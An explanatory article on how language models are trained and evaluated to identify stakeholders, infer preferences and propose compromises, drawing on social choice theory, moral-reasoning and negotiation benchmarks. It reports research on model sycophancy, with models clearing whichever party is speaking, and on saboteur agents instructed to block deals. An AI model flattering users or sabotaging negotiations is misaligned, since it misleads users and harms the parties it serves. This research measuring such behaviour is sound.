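# Training language models to infer conflicting stakeholder preferences and propose multi-party compromises

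## Parties, interests and rules for choosing a compromise

A language model is a computer program trained to predict the next word in a large body of writing, and then trained further to produce useful text. Most requests to a language model come from one person who wants help with their own task, such as writing a letter or a piece of code. Other requests involve several people who want different things. Roommates may ask for house rules they can all accept, or a council may want a paragraph on a road scheme that both sides could agree to. Since about 2022, researchers have been training models to infer what each person in a disagreement wants and to propose a compromise acceptable to everyone.

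The usual training methods are poorly suited to proposing compromises. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, pointed out that developers tune models to please one generic user, as if everybody's preferences were alike. That assumption is reasonable for summarising an article, where the facts settle what a good summary contains, but not for a question such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, on which people's preferences differ.

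To propose a compromise, the model or the people running it must first identify the stakeholders, meaning everyone whose interests the decision affects. The model then has to infer what each of them prefers, generate options and choose one. An early mistake carries through to the end, because even a perfectly fair way of choosing among options won't account for the interests of someone who was left out at the first step.

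### A dispute in a shared flat

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) tested an AI mediator (a neutral helper with no stake in the outcome) on a quarrel between three roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Two of the roommates, here called Ruth and Dan, have fixed preferences. Ruth needs strict quiet hours, wants guests no more than once a week and would rather clean the bathroom. Dan is relaxed about noise outside exam periods, likes having guests several days a week and would rather clean the kitchen.

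Ruth and Dan are parties to the dispute because they take part in the talks. The neighbour downstairs hears the noise but does not take part, so the neighbour is a stakeholder but not a party.

Suppose Ruth opens with "no guests on weekdays" and Dan with "guests whenever I like". These demands are their positions. An interest is the reason for a demand. Ruth has to study in the evenings, and Dan wants company. The distinction dates back at least to *Constructive Conflict* (Follett, 1925), which describes a disagreement in a Harvard library. Another reader wanted a window open and Follett wanted it shut, so they opened a window in the next room. The other reader got more air, Follett stayed out of the north wind, and neither gave up anything they cared about.

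Interests can be hard to find, partly because people hide them. Follett also described a wage dispute in Massachusetts in which the lowest-paid workers earned eight or nine dollars a week and their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. The employers still did not know what the workers thought they should have, and a model that took the $22.40 at face value would not have known either.

Each party also has a fallback value, which is what they get if there is no deal. Negotiation teachers derive it from the BATNA, the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *reservation price* page tells negotiators to list their alternatives, estimate what each is worth and take the best. The resulting walk-away point helps them avoid accepting a deal worse than that alternative or rejecting a better one. Suppose Ruth could move to a quieter, more expensive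 room, which she rates at 6 out of 10, and Dan could take a friend's spare room, which he rates at 3.

In this example, Ruth and Dan each have 10 points spread across the three issues, using invented weights. For Ruth, strict quiet hours are worth 6 points, having few guests is worth 2, and cleaning the bathroom instead of the kitchen is worth 2. For Dan, having guests often is worth 6, relaxed quiet hours are worth 2, and cleaning the kitchen is worth 2. They could meet halfway on every issue or trade one issue for another.

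| Issue | Halfway: Ruth | Halfway: Dan | Trade: Ruth | Trade: Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Guests | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Chores | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Fallback value | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The halfway plan looks fair but fails because Ruth does better by moving out. Under the trade, Dan has guests several days a week, they leave before strict quiet hours begin, and each roommate cleans the room they prefer. Both roommates score 8. Moving from the halfway plan to the trade is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The trade is also an integrative agreement, which creates extra value because Ruth and Dan weight the issues differently. A model given only their opening positions could not have found the trade.

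Rowe (2004), in *Notes on Negotiations 101*, taught that parties who want different things can sometimes both be satisfied, using the example of two people fighting over an orange when one wanted the peel and the other the juice. Rowe's students tended to object that such outcomes are uncommon because time, space and money are scarce. Partial versions are more common. For example, if one member of a couple loves cooking and the other loves cleaning, they would be foolish to split each job in half.

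The roommates' trade is a compromise in the sense that each party gives something up but still does better than with no agreement. Follett had a lower opinion of compromise. In *Constructive Conflict*, she describes it as both sides giving up part of what they want and later trying to get the rest. Only the chores clause would have met her standard, because it requires no sacrifice from anyone.

A consensus is a statement or plan that every member of a group agrees with. *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from a compromise with the example of a household dinner. People who each want a different meat (chicken, beef or lamb) may reach a consensus that dinner should include meat. They need a compromise to choose chicken tonight, because it is in the refrigerator, and leave beef and lamb for another day.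 Similarly, Ruth and Dan could both agree that the flat should be good for studying and for seeing friends, and still not know whether Dan's friends may come on Tuesday.

### Three plans, three rules

Pareto improvements are easy to defend because nobody loses. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* explains that most public policies hurt somebody, and the Pareto principle cannot settle whether to adopt those. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed asking whether the winners could compensate the losers. The encyclopedia gives the standard reply that if the winners do compensate them, everyone gains and the ordinary Pareto principle is enough, while without compensation the losers remain worse off.

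Bring in the third roommate, Lena, and suppose the three have narrowed their options to plans X, Z and Y, which each of them scores out of ten. No plan is a Pareto improvement on another. To pick one, they need a social welfare function, a formula that turns each person's score for a plan into one score for the group. Bakker and colleagues, who used such a formula at DeepMind to rank draft statements, take theirs from a set called the isoelastic family:

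W = [ (u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n ]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the scores of the n people, and α (alpha) measures aversion to inequality. The higher α is, the more a small gain for someone with a low score counts relative to the same gain for someone with a high score. If one person has 1 point and another has 10, a small gain counts equally for both at α = 0. It counts ten times as much for the person with 1 point at α = 1, and a hundred times as much at α = 2.

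Three members of the family come up often. At α = 0, the formula is the plain average, which economists call the utilitarian rule. At α = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the rule uses its limit, the nth root of the product of the n scores. This is the Nash rule, and the product alone ranks plans in the same order. As α goes to infinity, only the lowest score matters, which gives the maximin rule.

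| Plan | Ruth | Dan | Lena | Mean (α = 0) | Product (α = 1) | Minimum (α = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 9 | 1 | **6.67** | 90 | 1 |
| Z | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6.00 | **168** | 3 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 125 | **5** |

X has the highest mean, Z the highest product and Y the highest minimum. The roommates' preferences are fully known here, so better inference would not settle which option to choose. Whoever sets the rule decides who benefits most. For intermediate values of α, the choice is X up to about 0.46, Z from there to just under 2, and Y above that.

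The utilitarian rule can favor very unequal outcomes. Endriss (2010) notes in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* that it ranks an outcome of 101 for one person and 0 for another above 50 for each. Maximin can impose large losses on others for a tiny gain to the worst-off person. Choosing Y over Z lowers Ruth's score by 3 points and Dan's by 2 to raise Lena's by 2, and maximin would still select Y if Lena gained only a hundredth of a point. Maximin also ranks the scores (1, 2, 5) and (1, 3, 6) equally because it compares only the lowest score. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the worst-off first, then the next worst-off, and so on. Papers often call maximin "Rawlsian" after the philosopher John Rawls, although his own principle concerned what he called primary goods, not utility scores (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

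The Nash rule sits between the two. Its original form, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, uses fallback values, which the table leaves out. It multiplies the parties' gains over those values rather than their raw scores. If every roommate had a fallback of 2.5, Y would win with 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5, or about 15.6, against 5.5 × 4.5 × 0.5, or about 12.4, for Z. Fallbacks also matter to the utilitarian rule. If Lena alone could get 2 points by walking away, Lena would refuse X, and Z would then have the best average.

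Axioms can narrow the choice of welfare function, but they leave α open, and choosing it is a moral judgement. Bakker and colleagues cite a proof that any welfare function satisfying six reasonable axioms belongs to the isoelastic family. *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018) gives axioms for the same family, including treating everyone alike and, other things being equal, preferring the more equal outcome. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) reverses the convention for α used above, with α = 1 for the utilitarian rule and α = 0 for the Nash rule.

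All of this assumes that one person's 5 means the same as another's. Bakker and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. They treat preferences as "cardinal and comparable", meaning that the size of a score is meaningful and that scores from different people share one scale. Suppose Lena held the same opinions but used a scale ten times as long, scoring the plans 10, 30 and 50. The mean would now pick Y and the minimum would pick X, the reverse of their earlier choices. The product would still pick Z, because multiplying all of one person's scores by ten multiplies every plan's product by ten.

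However, the product depends on where each scale starts. If Lena adds 10 to each of her original scores, X has the highest product, while the ranking by mean stays the same. Nash's version avoids both problems by counting only gains over the fallback. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another solution to the problem of scale, which measures each person's gain as a share of the largest gain they could have hoped for. With fallbacks of zero, Z gives Ruth, Dan and Lena 80, 78 and 60 per cent of their best result, which is closer to an equal share than the other two plans come.

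A model that predicts everyone's scores puts them on one scale, but its 7 for Ruth may not mean the same as its 7 for Lena, and the welfare formula provides no way to check.

### How developers train the models

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect answers of the kind they want, such as well-written compromises, and continue training an existing model until it tends to produce similar ones. Because this method uses only good answers, Bhattacharyya and colleagues also trained their models on the contrast between good compromises and poor ones.

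A reward model predicts how much a person, or a judge, would approve of a text. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a model to give the preferred answer the higher score. The standard method, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out in detail, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

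If A and B have equal scores, there is a 50 per cent chance that a person prefers A. The chance rises to about 73 per cent if A scores 1 higher than B, and about 88 per cent if A scores 2 higher. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the comparisons people made.

When people disagree, pooling their comparisons is itself a rule for choosing between them. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a freely adjustable score for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by how often people prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative, which voting theorists call the Borda rule. In the flat example, Ruth and Dan both prefer X to Z and Z to Y, and Lena's order is the reverse, so the pooled model puts X first and Y last. The comparisons don't record Lena's score of 1. They would be the same if she had scored the plans 4.8, 4.9 and 5 and hardly cared, in which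 case the Nash rule would pick X too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also observes that comparisons from an unrepresentative group of contractors don't produce society's preference.

Real reward models make further errors because they have limited data and must score answers that nobody has rated. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees about them. One remedy for the lost information is to ask each rater for two comparisons instead of one, which under fairly mild conditions reveals enough about the mix of opinions to apply any social welfare function. Another is to predict each person's approval separately and then combine the predictions with a formula that everyone can inspect.

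In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the answer is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a reward model or from a fixed test, such as whether simulated parties reached a deal. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Halpern and colleagues warn that when this penalty is weak, a tiny difference in reward can produce a large change in what the model writes, so small errors in the reward can have large effects.

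Researchers also use language models as judges to grade texts against given criteria. This is far cheaper than asking people, but the grades need checking. Bergen and Kraus had OpenAI's GPT-4o flag flattering or validating remarks in mediation transcripts, and a human coder then removed the false alarms. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, score its own compromises and revise them, the scores went up but the compromises hardly improved.

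## Identifying who a decision affects

Requests for advice usually come from one person and describe the problem from that person's side. Dan might ask a chatbot whether to hold a birthday party in the flat on a Tuesday, mention that Ruth has an exam that week, and say nothing about the neighbour downstairs. The model has no list of stakeholders, so it has to work out from Dan's account who else the party would affect.

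### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) tests this skill as part of a wider examination of moral reasoning. It consists of 1,000 dilemmas, each with a checklist of criteria for good reasoning. In some dilemmas the model advises a person, and in others it is an AI agent that has to act. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma. Each criterion has a weight, from +3 for a critically important point to −3 for a critically harmful one.

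In one dilemma, a Himalayan expedition is studying how the body adapts to altitude. Alex, the team's most reliable climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness. Maya, a physiologist and Alex's close friend, thinks the team can go on while she monitors Alex. The checklist gives 3 points for recognising that Maya wants to go on, 3 for explaining that turning back could mean other people miss out on a treatment for oxygen deprivation, and 2 for considering the burden on the team if Alex gets worse. Advising the team to leave Alex behind with Maya has a weight of −3. No criterion covers what Alex wants. The absolute values of the weights add up to 51, so an answer that left out the future patients would lose only about 6 per cent of the total.

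A language model, GPT-oss-120b, grades whether the reasoning meets each criterion. Its grades match human graders' fairly well but far from perfectly (an F1 score of 76, where 100 would be full agreement). The researchers used it to grade the reasoning that 14 models from 2025 wrote before answering.

| Type of criterion | Average satisfied (%) | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying considerations | 52.7 | 32.1 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 69.1 (Qwen3-235B) |
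| Clear process | 53.6 | 32.1 (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | 71.0 (Qwen3-30B) |
| Logical process | 47.9 | 26.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 65.1 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Helpful outcome | 50.1 | 27.0 (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | 71.1 (GPT-5 mini) |
| Harmless outcome | 81.1 | 72.0 (GPT-oss-120b) | 85.5 (GPT-5 mini) |

Noticing who is affected has no separate score. The closest categories are "identifying" for naming those people and "logical process" for weighing their claims, but the experts put the expedition's future patients under logical process and Maya's wish under clear process. Individual failures are easier to interpret. In a dilemma about using AI for mental health support, Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the patients. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 often recommended a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps, which would be of little use to the roommates.

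Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, dispute the pessimistic reading of these results. They point out that the philosophers wrote checklists while the models wrote open-ended answers, and that a good answer selects the considerations it needs instead of listing them all. When they had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas, these captured between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of the content of the philosophers' checklists. The same models' open-ended answers scored between 68.2 and 71.9.

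The models can evidently identify more of the people affected than they mention in their answers. But a model's ability to list Dan's neighbour in a checklist doesn't help the neighbour if its advice leaves them out. The test also seems rather easy, since Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured 85.7 per cent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that appeared only in the models' checklists and 2,542 that appeared only in the human ones. The largest group of points unique to the models concerned practical wisdom and framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The humans had more unique points about effects on careers, relationships, institutions and the public (425 against 277), which would include many overlooked stakeholders.

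Zhu and Lazar also object to the human checklists. *MoReBench* told its experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 find and rewrite criteria that broke this rule, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes. The two models changed 44 per cent of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of that rise is probably justified, because some of the human criteria bundled several demands. But models decided which human demands were too specific, and naming a particular group of people is a specific demand. After the rewrite, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, so the revised checklists barely separate weak models from strong ones.

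The original study gives better reasons to doubt that the low scores mean poor reasoning. For closed models such as Gemini, the researchers could usually see only summaries of the notes, which may omit a stakeholder. The Gemini models' notes scored lowest, yet when Zhu and Lazar graded open-ended answers against the original checklists, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of the 13 models. *MoReBench* also had experts write high-quality arguments of about 500 words for 30 dilemmas. These averaged 0.53 for one group of experts and 0.55 for another, where 1 is a perfect score.

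Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas. They accept that a model may still fail in messier cases where it has to work out for itself what matters, and Dan's question about Tuesday is one of those cases.

### Asking for the missing people

If a model can list stakeholders but often doesn't, the obvious remedy is to ask it to. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) does this with a prompt and no further training. Its opening example is a city deciding whether to close two blocks of a street to cars. A model using ordinary step-by-step reasoning tends to pick a side within a few sentences and rarely names the shopkeepers whose customers drive in, the residents who would lose parking, the delivery drivers or the emergency crews.

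Their prompt tells the model to write a first-person story in five parts before it answers:

1. Describe the protagonist, including what they know.
2. List the stakeholders and what each has at stake.
3. Follow the consequences of each possible action for each stakeholder, at least two steps ahead.
4. State what remains uncertain.
5. Commit to a decision and explain it.

The story prompt was tested on 100 everyday dilemmas with four models: GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast. With an ordinary "think step by step" prompt, between 15 and 31 per cent of the outputs named at most one stakeholder, compared with 1.2 per cent or less on every model with the story prompt. In one dilemma, a crucial member of a project team falls ill. GPT-5.4 nano mentioned only "the team member" with the ordinary prompt, but named six stakeholders with the story prompt, including the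 customers and the manager's sponsor.

The new outputs were also usually at least five times as long, which might explain the gain. To check, Cooper and Velásquez wrote a plainer prompt that asked for detailed reasoning "from every relevant perspective" and allowed a similar length. It cut the failure rate to between 0 and 3 per cent, so a plain request to consider other perspectives prevents most of the worst omissions. The story prompt still produced more stakeholders on three of the four models. But when the researchers adjusted statistically for length, its advantage over the ordinary prompt disappeared on both Claude models.

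They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the prompt several times, with a model from another company grading the results. The final version requires at least six stakeholders, including future generations, with one sentence on what each has at stake and one thing unknown about each. The average number of stakeholders rose from 5.0 to 6.6 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 5.0 to 7.8 on Grok 4.1 Fast, while the outputs became shorter. GPT-5.4 nano, which already named about seven, did not improve.

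Counting the stakeholders a model names doesn't show whether it named the right ones. The study used no human raters, and a prompt that requires six stakeholders will tend to produce six whether the decision affects three people or thousands. A decision about Dan's party, for example, probably doesn't need a sentence on future generations. A person using the prompt can treat the list as suggestions to check.

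### Inventing a third option

Noticing another stakeholder can change the options as well as how to weigh them. If Dan remembers the neighbour, he might move the party to a café, which would also suit Ruth. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, studied whether models can come up with such options and how people and models judge them. They collected 307 dilemmas, each with two opposing options. About half came from film plots and the rest from scenarios about AI agents.

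Each dilemma then received two further options, a compromise and a reframed option. The compromise had to keep at least one core moral aim from each of the original options and state the trade-off as a concrete rule. The reframed option had to change the dilemma by adding a new moral principle, bringing in an absent stakeholder, or widening the time span or institutions involved. Both had to be realistic, ethically defensible and no longer than about 25 words. A compromise could meet these requirements and still leave somebody worse off than with no deal, because it had to preserve moral aims but not each person's interests.

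People wrote the extra options for 164 dilemmas. GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143, and the researchers filtered its output. Five people then chose among the four options in each dilemma, and the majority choice counted as the human answer. Fifteen models chose among the same options, shuffled, under five differently worded prompts.

| Who chose | Who wrote the extra options | Compromise (%) | Reframed (%) | Either (%) |
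|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 34.8 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| People | GPT-5 | 37.8 | 24.5 | 62.2 |
| Models (average of 15) | People | 25.9 | 15.0 | 41.0 |
| Models (average of 15) | GPT-5 | 52.1 | 29.9 | 82.0 |

People chose an alternative over the original pair of options about three times in five, whoever had written the alternatives. Models did so twice as often when GPT-5 had written them as when it had not. The two rows for models cover different dilemmas, which may explain part of this difference, but people faced the same change of dilemmas and their rate hardly changed. GPT-5 doesn't seem to be simply favouring its own writing either, because the difference between the two rates was 45 percentage points for GPT-5 and about 41 for the other models.

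On these figures, a developer who relied on model judges to evaluate proposed compromises would conclude that GPT-5's alternatives were about twice as attractive as the human ones, even though people chose both about equally often.

Choi and colleagues also compared the options people had written with ones from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B for the same dilemmas. The models' options generally won in direct comparisons and did better on detailed structural and ethical criteria, although better structure came with some loss of practicality. So the models can invent a plausible third option, but these comparisons don't show whether the people in the dilemmas, many of whom are film characters, would accept it.

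### Stakeholders played by a model

Some researchers ask models both to identify stakeholders and to supply their opinions. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) used this approach to measure conflict over three AI systems: one that blocks suspicious bank transactions, one that drives a car, and one that helps decide whether a patient needs surgery. GPT-4o listed the stakeholders for each system, including surgeons, nurses, patients with chronic conditions and family members for the surgery system.

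A second tool, also based on language models, predicted which risks from a standard catalogue applied to each stakeholder. The researchers repeated the predictions with reworded descriptions and kept a risk for a stakeholder only if it appeared under every wording that produced any risks. They counted a conflict whenever an item in the catalogue was labelled "risk" for at least one stakeholder and "not a risk" for at least one other.

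By this measure, stakeholders disagreed about 20 of 30 risks in fraud detection (66 per cent), 14 of 25 for the self-driving car (56 per cent) and 10 of 47 in medical diagnosis (21 per cent). The measure is crude because one dissenter among nine stakeholders counts as much as an even split. The rewording test was also so strict that most labels came out as "not a risk". A risk that failed the test for every stakeholder counted as agreement, so the low medical figure may partly reflect unstable predictions.

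The bigger difficulty is that no surgeon or patient took part. A model that knows only that someone is a "patient with a chronic condition" has to rely on general descriptions of such patients, and may substitute a stereotype for that person's interests. From the word "student", a model could guess that Ruth wants quiet evenings, but not that she would rather clean the bathroom than the kitchen, which was part of the deal that suited her.

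Simulated stakeholders may also be too easy to satisfy. Cooper and Velásquez had three model-played stakeholders debate a set of dilemmas. When the stakeholders had to choose from a fixed list of actions, only 6 per cent of debates ended in full agreement. In a later design, a moderator model wrote a proposal that incorporated each stakeholder's requests, and all three accepted it in 78 of the 82 debates that reached a vote. Cooper and Velásquez warn that this kind of convergence "is not stakeholder consent". Real people with money or health at stake might not agree so readily.

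A safer source is what people have said. *Stakeholder Suite* (Chenene, Rouhier et al., 2025) describes a system that the French energy company ENGIE uses to follow public debates about projects such as wind farms. The system starts from a list of known stakeholders and a collection of press articles, blog posts, social media posts and transcripts. A language model extracts one-sentence arguments from these texts, each with a link to its source paragraphs, and labels them as for, against or neutral. ENGIE's project teams can use the links to check whether a local association made the argument the system attributes to it.

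Ten users tried the system on nine projects and judged 75 per cent of about 200 arguments relevant or useful. A second model screens out arguments that their sources don't support. In a test, it caught 75 per cent of the bad arguments but also rejected 55 per cent of the good ones. Documents also leave out residents who never write anything down, and a public statement may give a position without the interest behind it, as the Massachusetts workers' demand for $22.40 did.

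### When only one side is talking

Someone asking for advice about a quarrel may describe the other side unfairly, and a model may accept that description. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the ELEPHANT benchmark to measure sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user too much. Part of the benchmark uses posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

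The researchers tested eight models on 2,000 posts in which the top comment found the poster at fault. On average, the models cleared the poster in 42 per cent of cases, with individual models ranging from 18 to 65 per cent. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable", but its answer left out the other people who use the park. A human commenter replied that visitors should take their rubbish home, because bins can attract vermin and make parks more dangerous.

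A lenient verdict on one post doesn't prove that a model favours whoever is speaking, since it may be lenient with everybody. ELEPHANT's both-sides test addresses this by pairing a post with a version of the same conflict told by the other person. The model reads each version in a separate chat and must say whether the writer was at fault. If it clears both writers, the pair counts as siding with the speaker. It is as if Ruth and Dan each asked about the same argument and each heard that they had done nothing wrong. (Models can also be biased when both people are in the same conversation, which is a matter for the section on assistants with several users.)

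Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran the test on 1,000 pairs with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They checked whether results from developer access, which most studies use, hold for public chat websites, which often add their own instructions, safety features and memory. DeepSeek cleared both sides in 82.3 per cent of pairs through developer access and 43 per cent through its chat website.

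That was an exception. ELEPHANT also measures how often a model validates the user's feelings, softens criticism and accepts the user's account of events. Across all the measures, Klem and Peters found that models were usually more sycophantic on the chat websites than through developer access, with odds more than seven times as high in the most extreme case. A rate measured through one can therefore overestimate or underestimate the rate through the other.

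Clearing both sides isn't always inconsistent, either. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the other version the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. A reasonable person might think neither did anything terrible. But the test allows only two answers, so a model that takes this view has to clear them both and counts as sycophantic.

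Cooper and Velásquez also tried their story prompt on the both-sides test. Three models cleared both people in 60 to 80 per cent of pairs, down from 90 to 100 per cent with the ordinary prompt. This suggests that listing the stakeholders first may help the absent person, but the sample had only ten prompts, and a larger trial could easily overturn the result.

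## Inferring preferences in a six-party negotiation game

When all the parties are in the same conversation, a model can infer their preferences from what each of them says and offers, rather than from one person's account of the others. Its guesses are hard to check with real people, because there is no record of their true preferences. Researchers therefore use games in which they assign each party's preferences in advance and hide them from the other players.

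### The sports park game

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts one such game from a classroom exercise. A company called SportCo wants to build a sports park in a harbour and has to negotiate with five other parties, all played by language models. They must settle five issues: whether to build on water or land, how far to protect wildlife, how many jobs to reserve for union members, how much the government lends SportCo, and how much SportCo pays nearby cities for lost tourism. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals.

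Every party has a private score for each option, with a maximum total of 100, and a threshold, which is its fallback value. For example, SportCo gives a $3 billion loan 35 points. The Department of Tourism, which would lend the money, gives that loan 10 points and a $1 billion loan 40 points.

| Party | Main concern | Threshold | Deal 1 | Deal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SportCo (veto) | Large loan | 55 | 54 | 59 |
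| Department of Tourism (veto) | Small loan | 65 | 72 | 74 |
| Environmental League | Wildlife | 50 | 47 | 47 |
| Labour Union | Union jobs | 50 | 88 | 81 |
| Other Cities | Compensation | 31 | 54 | 50 |
| Mayor | Large loan | 30 | 74 | 68 |

Both deals in the table allow some building on water, take precautions for wildlife, lend SportCo $2 billion and pay the cities $300 million. Deal 1 reserves the jobs for union members, and Deal 2 gives them two-thirds of the jobs. A deal passes if at least five parties reach their thresholds, including SportCo and the Department of Tourism, which each have a veto. Deal 1 fails because SportCo is one point short. Deal 2 passes, although the League would have been better off with no deal.

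SportCo opens with its favourite deal, and the six agents then speak in random order for 24 rounds, four turns each. On its turn, an agent sees the last six messages, reasons in a private scratchpad and posts a public reply. Agents may say which issues matter to them but may not reveal their scores. At the end SportCo proposes a final deal.

Over 20 runs with GPT-4, the best model tested, the final deal passed 81 per cent of the time and satisfied all six parties 33 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5's rates were 20 and 8 per cent. When the researchers removed an instruction to think about the other parties' preferences, GPT-4's rates fell to 60 and 15 per cent.

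Before any discussion, the researchers also asked each agent to guess every party's favourite option on each issue. GPT-4 was right 61 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 42 per cent. So GPT-4 could infer a good deal about the parties from their names and the project description, which raises the question of how much the discussion added.

### Greedy parties and saboteurs

In the main version of the game, every agent is told to compromise. Abdelnabi and colleagues also told some agents to be greedy, that is, to score as high as possible while still aiming for a deal. With a greedy Environmental League, the share of final deals that passed fell from 81 to 57 per cent. With a greedy SportCo, which writes the final proposal, it fell to 27 per cent.

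Greedy agents sometimes did well. In one run, the parties settled on the deal that gave the League its highest possible score. In another, the League offered to support the others on jobs, the loan and compensation, where it had no points at stake, in exchange for stronger wildlife protection. Agents instructed to compromise could also concede too much. One SportCo agent ended up proposing a deal worth 49 points to itself, six below its threshold.

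A saboteur was an agent told to prevent a deal, and it scored 150 if it succeeded. It could try to isolate one party by pushing for options that party would oppose and others might support. Deals passed in 63 per cent of games when the saboteur picked its own victim and in 58 per cent when the researchers named one. Victims named by the researchers also got lower scores in the final deal. But the drop from 81 per cent is partly due to a stricter test, because a game with a saboteur counted as a success only if all five other parties reached their thresholds.

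Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated these experiments with GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B. They confirmed that a greedy agent kept a higher score, that a named victim did worse, and that a greedy SportCo made agreement less likely. With a greedy League, however, the success rate rose from 55 to 80 per cent for GPT-4o mini and from 85 to 95 per cent for Qwen. With a saboteur that chose its own victim, Qwen's success rate was unchanged and GPT-4o mini's rose to 90 per cent. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other parties may make concessions earlier when one is difficult. With only 20 runs per condition, chance could also account for some of these differences.

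### Does the game measure negotiation?

García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) raised a more basic objection in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*. They had a single model read the rules of SportCo, reason once and propose a final deal without talking to anyone. With GPT-4o mini, this deal passed in 90 per cent of runs, compared with 80 per cent after a full six-party discussion.

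The rules make this possible because they describe the Environmental League's worry about dolphins and sea lions and the cities' demand for compensation. SportCo can guess that the cities would reject a deal with no compensation and might accept $300 million. The other parties don't vote either. The program counts a party as agreeing whenever the final deal reaches its threshold, so the other parties can influence the result only by persuading SportCo.

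García and colleagues conclude that the game doesn't measure communication or negotiation, but their results are more mixed. With a longer prompt that asked for more steps of reasoning, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 30 per cent of runs alone and 70 per cent with discussion. Qwen 2.5 32B satisfied all six parties in 30 per cent of its discussions and never did so alone. Each condition had only ten runs. There is strong evidence that a model can often guess a deal that suits five parties, but much weaker evidence that it can guess one that suits all six.

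They also found that 62 of the 77 acceptable deals they counted allowed no Pareto improvement. The game is therefore a weak test of whether a model can improve a poor compromise, as in the roommates' trade.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues disputed the game's use for ranking models. Mistral-Small succeeded in 80 per cent of runs of the sports park game but in no runs of another game from the original study, in which Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Removing the instruction to consider the other parties' preferences cut GPT-4o mini's success rate from 60 to 5 per cent under one prompt but did not change Qwen2.5-72B's.

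They also wrote a simple program in which each party in turn adjusts the current deal, one randomly chosen issue at a time, until the deal meets that party's threshold. Without using language, the program found a passing deal in 63 per cent of runs and satisfied all six parties in 47 per cent, more often than GPT-4 had. The original version of the game has become easy for newer models. Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, reached passing deals in 90 and 95 per cent of runs, though they satisfied all six parties in only 65 and 55 per cent.

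### How many deals can pass?

Abdelnabi and colleagues counted 55 deals that would pass, 12 of which satisfied all six parties, and Carrasco Pollo and colleagues got the same numbers. García and colleagues counted 77 and attributed the difference to a bug in the original code.

More specifically, the published scores suggest that the count of 77 includes deals that pass only with a bonus for SportCo. Under its instructions, SportCo gets 10 extra points if everyone agrees. Exactly 22 deals satisfy the other five parties but give SportCo between 45 and 54 points without the bonus, too few to pass. Adding them to the 55 deals that pass without it gives 77.

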